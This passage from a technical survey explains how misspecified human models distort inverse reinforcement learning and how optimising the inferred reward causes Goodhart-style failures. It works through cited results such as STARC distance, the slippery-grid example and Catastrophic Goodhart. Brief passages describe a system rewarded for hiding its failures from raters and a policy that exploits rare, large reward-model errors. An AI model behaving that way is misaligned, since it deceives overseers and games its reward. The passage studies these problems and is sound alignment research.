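Adding procrastination to the model may not always be right. People also put things off because some days are more convenient than others, and an observer who sees only when they finish may be unable to tell this from procrastination. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) compares two people who each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no bias towards the present, and the other counts everything after today at 80 per cent of its value. Under suitable assumptions about how the bother of paying varies from day to day, their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5 per cent on every day.

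Heidhues and Strack then work out what an economist would estimate from unlimited data on a person who has no present bias and five days to finish a task. The economist knows the exact probability of finishing on each day, the person's long-run patience, and the mean and variance of the daily payoffs. The economist's only error is assuming the wrong shape for the payoff distribution, which is actually flat. Assuming any of four standard shapes gives an estimate between 0.56 and 0.82, where 1 means no bias, so the economist concludes that the person is a procrastinator.

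The mistake is almost undetectable from the fit. The average log-likelihood per person is −1.59187 under a bell curve and −1.59186 under the true model. By the formula for the odds, an economist would need data from at least 150,000 people to favour the true model by 20 to 1, and one who never considered the true shape would not discover the error at all. In a variant where the person actually has a slight present bias, the estimate eventually moves further from the truth as days are added.

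Alice's learner missed a real bias because it assumed optimality. A wrong assumption about daily payoffs leads the economist to infer a bias that does not exist. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) similarly warns that choosing the wrong model of human error in inverse reinforcement learning can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

### Ninety-nine days of boring work

When Alice did the task, the learner at least saw an action it had not predicted. Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who spends 99 boring days working toward a goal on day 100 is more troubling, because the unpredicted action comes only on the last day and is a small part of the evidence. A learner that understands the goal could also predict the last day correctly, but small errors elsewhere in its model may easily reduce its accuracy by more than it gains on that day.

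Bayes' rule weighs hypotheses by the probability they gave to what happened, so a comparison of log scores (the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities) shows how this can go. Suppose the "enjoys boring work" hypothesis predicts boring work with 99 per cent probability every day, including day 100. Its score is

99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.6

The hypothesis that includes the goal correctly expects something different on day 100, but it slightly overestimates how often people take a day off. It gives what actually happens a probability of 94 per cent each day, for a score of

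100 × ln 0.94 ≈ −6.2

The wrong reward is favored by odds of about 1.8 to 1, and after ten such people by about 350 to 1. An error of a few percentage points about days off affects the odds more than a complete misunderstanding of what these people want. The longer they have to work before reaching the goal, the smaller the error that can produce this result.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that this happens only in a toy example. The example treats studying as "boring work", but real people read particular chapters in a particular order and skip what will not be in the exam. A learner that understood the goal could predict such details, and over many days these small successes should give it a better score than a learner that did not.

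Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable, but point to a case where a similar hope failed. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, so one would expect a program that models the trees to predict the next word better than one that only tracks which words tend to follow which. When they wrote in 2017, the programs without trees were doing better. Their explanation was that knowledge of the tree helps mainly in statistically uncommon cases, which contribute little to the average score. Understanding someone's plan might likewise improve predictions only in rare cases.

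The analogy shows that the better explanation can lose, but it does not show how often that would happen with human plans. The objection is also stronger for some data than for others. A learner with a detailed record of how someone studies has a good chance of noticing that the studying is for an exam, but a learner that knows only the hours studied does not.

The data that are easiest to collect in bulk are often unhelpful. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services mostly record brief snapshots of many people, which are too short to show anyone's plan unfold. Even when a company follows one person for years, it sees only what they do online. It may have a record of a student reading course notes every evening but none of the exam or the job that followed. If day 100 is missing from the record, a model in which people enjoy boring work fits it perfectly, and data from a million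 more students will only make the learner more confident in that model.

The learner's predictions fail if a short cut appears, because someone who only wanted the goal will take it, while the learner predicts that they will carry on with the boring work. Steinhardt and Evans think that even data from many different situations would not expose every wrong reward. They give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks, or may believe that he would start again. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including many that never occur.

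Other people would say, from their experience of addiction, that Bob is addicted. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such insight can easily be written into a model as a formal assumption. One possible solution is to predict what Bob would choose after careful reflection and count only that as evidence of his values, but they consider how to turn this into a workable algorithm an open problem. They argue that without something like this, standard inverse reinforcement learning would not identify Bob's values even from an infinite series of varied situations.

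## How large the error can become

In the pond example, the learner used a probability one quarter as large as the walker's own estimate, and it inferred a penalty four times too large. If the error in inferred rewards were always about as large as the error in the model behind them, better surveys and better psychology would steadily bring those rewards closer to what people want.

Published proofs reach different but compatible conclusions about how large the error can become, because they concern different kinds of reward function and measure the damage in different ways. In one set of results, any error in the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward no closer to the truth than complete indifference would be. In another, the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model. A third limits how much reward a learner can lose when its dynamics differ from the demonstrator's.

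### A distance between reward functions

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses an all-or-nothing test. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way or, in a weaker version, if they have the same best policies. This test doesn't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate switched to a graded measure in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

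The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of how much the preferences they represent differ. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the list a long way but doesn't change which behaviour is best. Preferring A to B by 0.01 units gives almost the same list as preferring B to A by 0.01 units, even though the two preferences are opposite.

The STARC distance, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, first removes the differences that have no effect on how policies compare. Skalse and Abate prove that there are exactly three kinds. One can multiply all rewards by a positive number. One can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back, adjusted for the discount, when the person leaves (this is called potential shaping). And one can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For each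 reward function, the method takes the smallest version that shaping and moving reward between outcomes can produce, and rescales it to length 1. The distance is then

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖R₁′ − R₂′‖

where R₁′ and R₂′ are the rescaled versions.

For a single choice among three dishes, this amounts to subtracting the average value and rescaling. If A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone, some possible inferences lie at these distances from the truth:

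| Inferred values of A, B and C | STARC distance |
|---|---|
| 12, 11, 10 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.09 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

The third inference ranks the dishes correctly but is not quite at zero, because the ordering also includes policies that choose at random. Someone with the true values is indifferent between B and a coin toss for A or C, while someone with values of 3, 1 and 0 prefers the coin toss.

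A distance of 0.5 is also the distance between any real preference and complete indifference. Skalse and Abate describe it as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, where roughly speaking one carries no information about the other, but by their formula that distance is 0.71. Either way, a guarantee of 0.5 is very weak.

The measure limits regret. If the inferred reward rates a new policy at least as highly as the current one, switching to it loses at most a fixed multiple of d, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. This limit is reasonably sharp, because for any two reward functions some such switch loses at least a smaller fixed multiple of d.

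### The slippery grid

Skalse and Abate call a learner's model robust to an error, up to a distance ε, if every reward function that the learner could use to explain the person's behaviour is within ε of the person's real one. The learner must also come within ε when its model is correct, and must never see behaviour that its model rules out. The Boltzmann model is robust in this sense exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward function.

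Even small errors in the dynamics or the discount factor can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's dynamics differ at all from the person's, the error in the inferred preferences cannot be guaranteed to stay below any bound smaller than 0.5. The same holds for the discount factor, as long as actions make some difference to what happens next. Both theorems cover learners that assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy.

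Their example is a square grid on which someone can step up, down, left or right. The edges wrap round, so a step off the right side leads back to the left. On a firm version of the grid, every step goes where it should. On a slippery version, a step to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and steps in the other directions slip in the same way. Two reward functions pay for each move as follows:

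| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |

On the slippery grid, a step right is worth (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 on average under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under the second. Under both rewards, a step left is worth −1 on average and a step up or down is worth 0. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would therefore go right 53 per cent of the time, up and down 20 per cent each, and left 7 per cent, whichever of the two rewards they had. On the firm grid, nobody moves diagonally, so the first reward favors going right, the second favors going left, and the distance between them is 1.

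Suppose a learner wrongly believes that the person is on the firm grid. It sees them choose right 53 per cent of the time and concludes that a straight move to the right is worth 1 unit to them. If the person has the second reward, they want to avoid that move. A robot with a better grip, acting on the inferred reward, would go straight right at every step and lose the person 1 unit each time.

The figure of 0.5 is consistent with this. When two opposite rewards produce identical behaviour, the learner has to give the same answer for both. Since the two rewards are 1 apart, that answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

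The example still works when the slip is rare, but the second reward has to be more extreme. If a step to the right slips diagonally once in 100 times, the diagonal moves must be worth 199 units to offset a reward of −1 for going straight. If it slips once in 1,000 times, they must be worth 1,999. A large enough reward can therefore cause the same problem however small the error in the dynamics is.

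An error in the discount factor, γ, can do the same damage. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone can travel from one place to another directly or by way of a stop. Adding 90 units to the reward for the first leg of the indirect route and subtracting 100 from the reward for the second makes no difference to a person with γ = 0.9, because a loss of 100 one step later counts as a loss of 90. Their behaviour is therefore the same whether or not their reward function includes this change. At γ = 0.89, however, the change makes the indirect route worth 90 − 89 = 1 unit more, and at γ = 0.91 it makes the route worth 1 unit less. A change a hundred times as large would raise or lower the route's value by 100 units, enough to outweigh almost anything else in the reward function.

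### Errors that do no harm

A wrong rationality parameter β is harmless by the same measure. A learner that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 infers rewards half their real size, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2023 for any two positive values of β, and for the corresponding parameter in the maximum causal entropy model.

The result depends on the learner being free to rescale the whole reward function. At the pond, the learner takes the detour's penalty of 2 as known. Suppose it has the right probability of falling in, 0.2, but assumes β = 2. From the detour rate of 88 per cent, it infers a reward gap of 1 instead of 2, and solves 0.2 × c − 2 = 1 to get a penalty for falling in of 15 instead of 20. If roadworks raise the detour's penalty to 3.5, the learner expects to lose only 3 on the bank and takes that route, although the real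 expected loss is 4. Many practical set-ups fix one reward in advance like this to give the others a scale.

The Boltzmann model tolerates more error if the learner only needs to identify the best action. A learner that uses it assumes that actions chosen more often are more valuable, so it will identify the best action in every state as long as the person chooses that action most often, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. For example, if someone takes the best action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise, the learner will identify the best action but misjudge how much worse the alternatives are.

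A learner that assumes optimal behaviour cannot pass Skalse and Abate's test for small ε, even when its assumption is correct, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, a diner who always orders dish A might value dishes A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 or at 2, 0 and 1. These rewards are 0.5 apart, but the diner orders A under both.

### How much of the problem is ambiguity

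A learner that knew the grid was slippery could not tell the two rewards apart either. This partial identifiability is harmless as long as the learner also acts on the slippery grid, where both rewards rank all policies in the same order. An error in the learner's model of the dynamics makes it harmful, because the learner then judges rewards by different averages from the ones that made the two look alike, and the two rewards no longer rank policies the same way.

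The sudden jump to a distance of 0.5 comes from this ambiguity. Without it, a wrong model can have a much more gradual effect. At the pond, where the penalty for falling in was the only unknown, a learner that assumed a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.2 would infer a penalty of about 21 instead of 20. It could not also infer a reward of 199 for an event that it thinks never happens, because no other reward was unknown.

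Limiting the size of rewards can rule out the extreme ones. Suppose every reward on the grid is between -2 and 2, and steps slip once in 100 times. If the person's choices show that going right is worth 1 unit on average, a move to the right that doesn't slip must be worth between 0.99 and 1.03. The learner that ignores slipping infers 1, which is nearly correct.

This kind of limit does not remove the theorem's counterexamples, though, because one can shrink them. If the straight move is worth −0.01 and the diagonal moves 1.99, going right is worth 0.01 on average. The person goes right 25.3 per cent of the time and left 24.8 per cent. The STARC distance on the firm grid is still 1, because the measure does not depend on how strong a preference is. So a learner needs both a limit on the rewards and behaviour that shows a clear preference.

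Another theorem in the same work shows how strict this way of judging is. If a behavioural model has behaviour changing smoothly with the reward, as the Boltzmann formula does, then even a very slight difference between the observed behaviour and the model rules out any guarantee below a distance of 1. For example, someone who picks A over B 51 per cent of the time has the opposite reward from someone who picks it 49 per cent of the time, so an error of two percentage points is enough to mistake one for the other. Requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size does not help, because nearly all of that size could consist of loans that have no effect on behaviour, with only a weak real preference making up the rest.

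Even with a perfect model, a learner with finite data always sees slightly wrong frequencies. By this standard, it could make no guarantee that holds for everyone at once, but it can still learn something about a person with strong preferences.

### A bound that shrinks with the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by a few adjustable numbers, called weights, on which it can depend in any way. They measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true weights, and the behavioural model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. They also assume that the data single out one reward function, so they do not address partial identifiability.

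The first theorem applies to any record of behaviour in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. However small a model error one allows, one can construct a person who differs from the model by less than that, but whose true weights are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance possible.

In one example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1. A weight near 0 makes low points more rewarding, and a weight near 1 makes high points more rewarding. From a single recorded choice, at 1, the learner infers a weight near 1. But the person's weight is really near 0, and they have a fixation on a tiny interval around 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. Narrowing the interval can make the fixation's effect on the person's overall behaviour, and therefore the model error, as small as one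 likes.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The construction starts from the recorded actions and works backward to a hypothetical person whose bias makes exactly those actions likely, while almost identical actions remain very unlikely. A real person's biases do not depend on which actions were recorded.

Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of the probability of each action, as a function of the weights, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

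expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × model error

where the model error is an average over the situations that the person actually gets into. Because the left side is squared, cutting the model error to a quarter halves the limit on the distance.

In the pond example, suppose the learner assumes a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.2 and knows that the penalty lies between 20 and 22. The limit on its error is then about 1.2 units, and the actual error is 1.05. If the learner instead uses the original survey's probability of 0.05 and knows only that the penalty lies between 20 and 80, the limit is about 7,000 units and the actual error is 60. The limit becomes useless because a walker with a penalty of 80 would almost always take the detour. A slightly higher or lower penalty would hardly change their behaviour, so c is almost zero.

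Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. It roughly requires that if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid on which going up is the best move when the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so someone who nearly always goes up could have a low weight or a high one.

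For false beliefs about the dynamics, they limit the model error itself:

model error ≤ 2 × number of actions × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × distance between the dynamics

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, and the distance is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any one state and action. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.1 limits the model error to 80. The fourfold mistake at the pond produced a model error of only 0.83. A similar formula covers the discount factor, where an error of 0.01 (0.89 instead of 0.9) gives a limit of about 7. These limits are loose, but they go to zero as the learner's assumptions improve.

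Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a single reward function, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that may not hold in typical cases. They also object to measuring distance by the weights, because nearby weights can represent opposite preferences.

### Experiments with gradually worse models

Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in 2022, first on three small grids. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 units or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. There was lava in between, and each step had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. The learner had to infer what the goal was worth. The researchers made the person either underestimate the chance of going astray or act too impatiently, and increased each bias step by step. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the model error, and small model errors always went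 with small reward errors.

They found the same result in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the landing pad's location. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or had not finished learning the game.

For a test with real people, the researchers recorded 10 players and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers then changed the learner's model in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model became more like the players.

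This is encouraging, because nobody designed the players' mistakes to suit the theorem. But the learner had only one number to infer in every experiment, which left little room for the ambiguity that causes trouble on the slippery grid. The "real" behaviour in the last test also came from a program that imitated a pooled record of ten people. The test mixed that behaviour with near-perfect play, which is only one of many ways a model can be partly right.

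*Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested a wider range of biases from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong behavioural model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

The "good" in the title refers to a further finding, which Hong and colleagues mention, that a learner can sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from one who acts optimally, if it knows what kind of irrationality the person has. Suppose someone walks ten minutes for dish A when they could eat dish B on the spot. If the learner knows that this person counts anything delayed at half its value, it can conclude that A is worth more than twice as much as B to them. The same walk by a perfectly patient person would show only that A is worth more than B.

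### Lost reward instead of a wrong reward

Viano and colleagues ask how much worse a learner performs because it watched someone whose actions had different consequences. They compare it with a learner that watched a demonstration under its own dynamics. Both learners act in the same environment, and the true reward determines their scores. The difference between the scores is at most

γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × distance between the dynamics

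with the distance defined as before. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another makes a distance of 0.1.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a learner's total return lies between −10 and 10. A distance of 0.1 then limits the loss to 9 out of a possible 20. At γ = 0.99, the same distance gives a limit of 990 when the largest possible loss is 200, so the limit is uninformative. The limit is informative only for distances below 2(1 − γ)/γ, which at γ = 0.99 is about 0.02, or one percentage point of probability.

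At γ = 0.99, someone who looks ahead effectively cares about the next hundred steps or so. The square appears because the learner can go wrong at each of those steps, and each mistake can affect its rewards for about a hundred more.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the formula's maximum. In Viano and colleagues' example, one action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 unit per step forever, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives −1 per step forever. The good action always works for the learner, but for the demonstrator it fails 5 per cent of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner tries to spend as much time in each state as the demonstrator did, so it takes the bad action 5 per cent of the time. It therefore loses 0.9 units at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, which are a tenth and a hundredth of the maximum, respectively.

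The inferred reward in this example ranks the good state above the bad one, so a learner that maximised it would always take the good action and lose nothing. At the pond, the learner also chose the right route, but its inferred reward was badly wrong. A limit on lost return in one environment therefore does not limit how wrong the inferred reward can be.

### Comparisons when part of the situation is hidden

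In June 2026, Zolnouri and Cayci extended this kind of guarantee to pairwise comparisons in which the learner has to estimate a hidden state, such as a user's goals. The learner updates its estimate after each observation using a slightly wrong model, so every update adds new error. Whether these errors accumulate depends on how quickly old ones fade.

The proof uses two measures of overlap. The first compares where the hidden state is likely to go next from two different starting points, and takes the worst case. It is 1 if the starting point makes no difference and 0 if two starting points never lead to the same place. The second does the same for the observations that different hidden states produce. Zolnouri and Cayci require

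α = (1 − overlap of next states) × (4 − 3 × overlap of observations) < 1

and prove that the accumulated error in the estimate is then at most 1 / (1 − α) times the error that a single step adds. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error at most doubles, however long the conversation.

The condition is hard to meet in the case that motivates the work. People usually keep the same goal for much of a conversation, so two users whose goals differ now will mostly have different goals a moment later. If the overlap of next states is only 0.05, the overlap of observations has to exceed 0.98, so the condition holds only if what users write reveals almost nothing about their goals. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors need not accumulate when it fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they won't.

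When the condition holds, the bound on the error in the inferred weights has three parts. The first comes from the number of comparisons, the second from the model of the hidden state, and the third from a correction that the method adds when the comparisons leave some combination of weights undetermined (partial identifiability). Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner already has.

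### Why the results differ

| Result | Which rewards are possible | What it measures | Worst case or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee below 0.5 | Any value for every combination of state, action and next state | STARC distance, in any environment | Worst case over all rewards |
| Large errors from a tiny bias | A set of adjustable weights | Squared distance between weights | Worst case, with a bias built around the data |
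| Error shrinks with the model error | Weights that the data determine uniquely | Squared distance between weights | Average over possible records |
| Limit on lost return | One value for each state | True reward lost in the learner's own environment | Worst case for a given mismatch |

Suppose again that steps on the grid slip once in 100 times and the learner assumes they never do. If every kind of move can have its own reward, the person might value diagonal moves at 199 and dislike going straight, and the learner cannot find out. If the designer instead allows only a single weight on any movement to the right, slipping makes no difference and the learner infers the weight exactly. If rewards depend only on where the person is, the pair of opposite rewards in the example cannot arise. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between −1 and 1, Viano and colleagues' formula then limits the loss to 1.8 out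 of 20.

The size of the error depends on the environment as much as on the rewards. The opposite rewards lead to the same best behaviour on the slippery grid, but they can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward weights because nobody knows in advance where an inferred reward will be used, and a new environment can magnify a small difference. Skalse and Abate include the environment in their distance measure and show that the guarantee fails whether they use the person's dynamics, the learner's or a third set.

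The optimistic results seem a better guide for a learner with a few well-chosen features and varied data. The pessimistic ones apply more directly to a large neural network, which could represent many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate suggest that a guarantee might need to cover only simple rewards, if people's real rewards are probably simple and the learner also prefers simple ones. They note that someone would still have to make sure the true reward is among those covered. If a designer narrows the possibilities too far, the missing-feature problem returns, and a person who wants a quiet flat again seems to enjoy paying high rent.

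Hong and colleagues warn that if someone relies on their theorem's limit on the error where log-concavity fails, the inference could be catastrophically bad without anyone knowing it.

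## What happens when the wrongly inferred reward is optimised

An error in the inferred reward does no harm until a system acts on that reward. A system that optimises the reward compares many options and picks the one with the highest inferred reward. An option can rank highest because it is good or because the learner has overestimated it, and the more options the system compares, the larger the overestimates it will find.

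Suppose a canteen offers 10 dishes that a regular would enjoy equally. The learner's estimate for each dish has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The dish with the highest estimate is still overestimated by 1.5 units on average. With 1,000 dishes, the average overestimate rises to 3.2 units.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. Each corresponds to an error a learner can make.

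The canteen is an example of regressional Goodhart, where selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. In inference, these errors come from random noise, so even a learner with a good model will overestimate some dishes if it has seen only ten lunches.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the measure tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. This can happen to a learner whose model is roughly right only in situations like those in its data. For example, the simulated arm that learned to spin instead of reaching moved faster than any arm in the training data. Wrong dynamics can have the same effect, as when the learner from the pond moved to the stream.

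Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the measure does not change the goal in the expected way. In the town where the learner had no feature for noise, quieter flats had higher rents, but raising a flat's rent will not make it quieter. Even a correct model can fail like this. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building enough windmills in a windy area can alter the wind that made the area attractive.

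In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different goals exploits the reward. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. If a letting site recommended flats using a reward that wrongly favours high rent, landlords would have a reason to raise their rents. A wrong assumption about what raters can see similarly rewards a system for hiding its failures. Whether that case is adversarial or causal depends on whether the system has goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

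### A score of 3 that is worth 1.5

Suppose the true values of the available options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner's score for each option is its true value plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

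expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

so an option scored 3 is worth 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5 on average. Half of the variation in scores comes from error, and so does half of any high score, on average.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but it is the mildest one. A higher score always means a higher expected value, so more optimisation never makes things worse on average. If the system picks the top-scoring option out of 1,000, it gets 2.3 units of true value on average, compared with 0 for a random pick and 3.2 for a perfect learner.

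*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayes' rule can deal with this variant. A learner that knows how large its errors tend to be can shrink its estimates to account for them, which matters when some estimates are more reliable than others. If one option's score of 3 has an error variance of 1, it shrinks to 1.5, while another's score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 2, so the second option is better. However, a misspecified learner does not know how large its errors are. The learner at the pond became so sure of its inflated penalty for falling in that it would hardly shrink the estimate.

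### When the errors are systematic

The formula assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value. Errors from a wrong model usually are related to it, because a single mistake in the model affects many options systematically.

For example, suppose someone's enjoyment of a cup of tea with s spoonfuls of sugar is 4s − s², so that they like two spoonfuls best. The learner has seen them rate only cups with one spoonful or less, and its model assumes that each spoonful adds the same amount. Its best-fitting line is 3s + 0.17, which is never off by more than 0.17 units in the range it has seen. Beyond that range, the two come apart:

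| Spoonfuls | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 30.2 | −60 |

A little optimisation helps, because the second spoonful does improve the drink. Further optimisation adds more than the person likes best, and eventually so much that they could not drink it.

The same thing happens in the flats example without any extreme values. When the learner applies the inferred preference for high rent to the town where quiet flats are cheap, a flat that it scores at 3 is worth −3 on average. The more strongly a letting site selects for high scores there, the noisier the flats it recommends.

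For bell curves with mean zero, a more general formula covers both random and systematic errors:

expected true value = score × (V + C) ÷ (V + E + 2C)

V is the variance of the true value, E is the variance of the error, and C is the covariance between the true value and the error. If the error is independent of the true value, C is zero and the formula is the same as before. If C is below −V, as it is in the town with cheap quiet flats, the expected true value falls as the score rises.

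### A reward that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimising a reward that omits something people value can be arbitrarily harmful. In their model, the harm comes from competition for limited resources, so it can occur even when the learner correctly judges how much people care about the features the reward includes.

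"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the world by a list of attributes, such as the diversity of what a website recommends. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot optimises a reward that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its reward, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

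In their example, a website has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the system's objective because they are hard to measure. Suppose (these starting values are made up) that revenue and engagement begin at 2 and the other two at 6, for a total of 16. If the system first uses up the spare attention, revenue and engagement rise to about 3.7 each and the total reaches 19.5. To raise them further, it has to take attention away from diversity and well-being. If neither can go below 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, below the starting total.

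The second theorem shows that optimisation can eventually push true utility below any given level if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is guaranteed for every increasing reward that omits an attribute if, and only if, the problem satisfies a condition called compactness. Ignoring the attributes' minimum values, compactness requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while resources suffice and utility stays above a fixed level, so gains in one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

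The condition excludes cases like one in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the optimised reward is y. Giving up a unit of x allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising y also maximises true utility.

Neth raises two objections to the theorem. First, the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and sometimes it can't. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), true utility is their sum, neither can go below 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. A system that optimises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True utility falls if the system started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly if it started with 2 of each. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimisation can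 do harm in those cases too.

Both objections seem right, and they affect the theorem's guarantee of unlimited harm more than its explanation of how harm occurs. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. It may do better research at first, but eventually it floods journals with variations of the same paper. This can happen even if quality has a lower limit.

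### How a small average error can cause a large loss

Checking that the learned reward is accurate on average before optimising it may not prevent such failures. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that low error on the training data does not ensure low regret.

Suppose ordinary attempts at a task are worth between 0 and 5 units, and one attempt in 1,000 is of a kind worth −90. The learned reward is correct except that it gives this kind +10. Its average error on the training data is only 0.1 units, but a policy trained to maximise it will choose this kind of attempt every time and score 95 units less per attempt than the best policy.

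If the average error is ε and a kind of behaviour makes up a share p of the data, the error on that behaviour can be as large as ε/p. If the data cover everything that could happen, a low enough average error rules out a large loss, but it may have to be extremely low. With 10,000 equally common kinds of behaviour, the average error must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee an error of no more than 1 unit on each. A chatbot can write far more answers than any set of comparisons could cover.

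The inferred reward can also be wrong about something common. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward that adds a little credit for an intermediate goal to the reward for the final one. Reaching the final goal earns M units, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. Staying at the intermediate goal earns M/20 per step. If a full round trip to the final goal takes, say, 100 steps, pursuing it earns only about M/100 per step, so the optimal policy is to stay at the intermediate goal for ever.

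A learner that infers preferences from behaviour can easily mistake means for ends, because people spend so much time on means. If it watches a student work for an exam, it may give studying a small reward of its own. A system that optimised this reward on the student's behalf might keep them studying and never enter them for the exam.

### A penalty for leaving the original policy

When developers train a chatbot on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour. The system then maximises

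inferred reward − λ × D(new policy ‖ original policy)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the system close to the kind of answer on which the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether this works depends partly on how often very large errors occur.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Returns on financial investments are distributed this way. If the chance under the original policy is 1/t², one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If the policy changes so that one answer in 100 does, the average inferred reward rises by at least 10 units, and the divergence is only 0.08. With errors above a million, one answer in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence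 falls to about 0.00015. By using rarer and larger errors, a policy can raise its inferred reward without limit with almost no penalty. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes.

A bell curve is light-tailed, so large errors are so rare that making them common requires a large divergence from the original distribution. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 units requires a divergence of at least 50.

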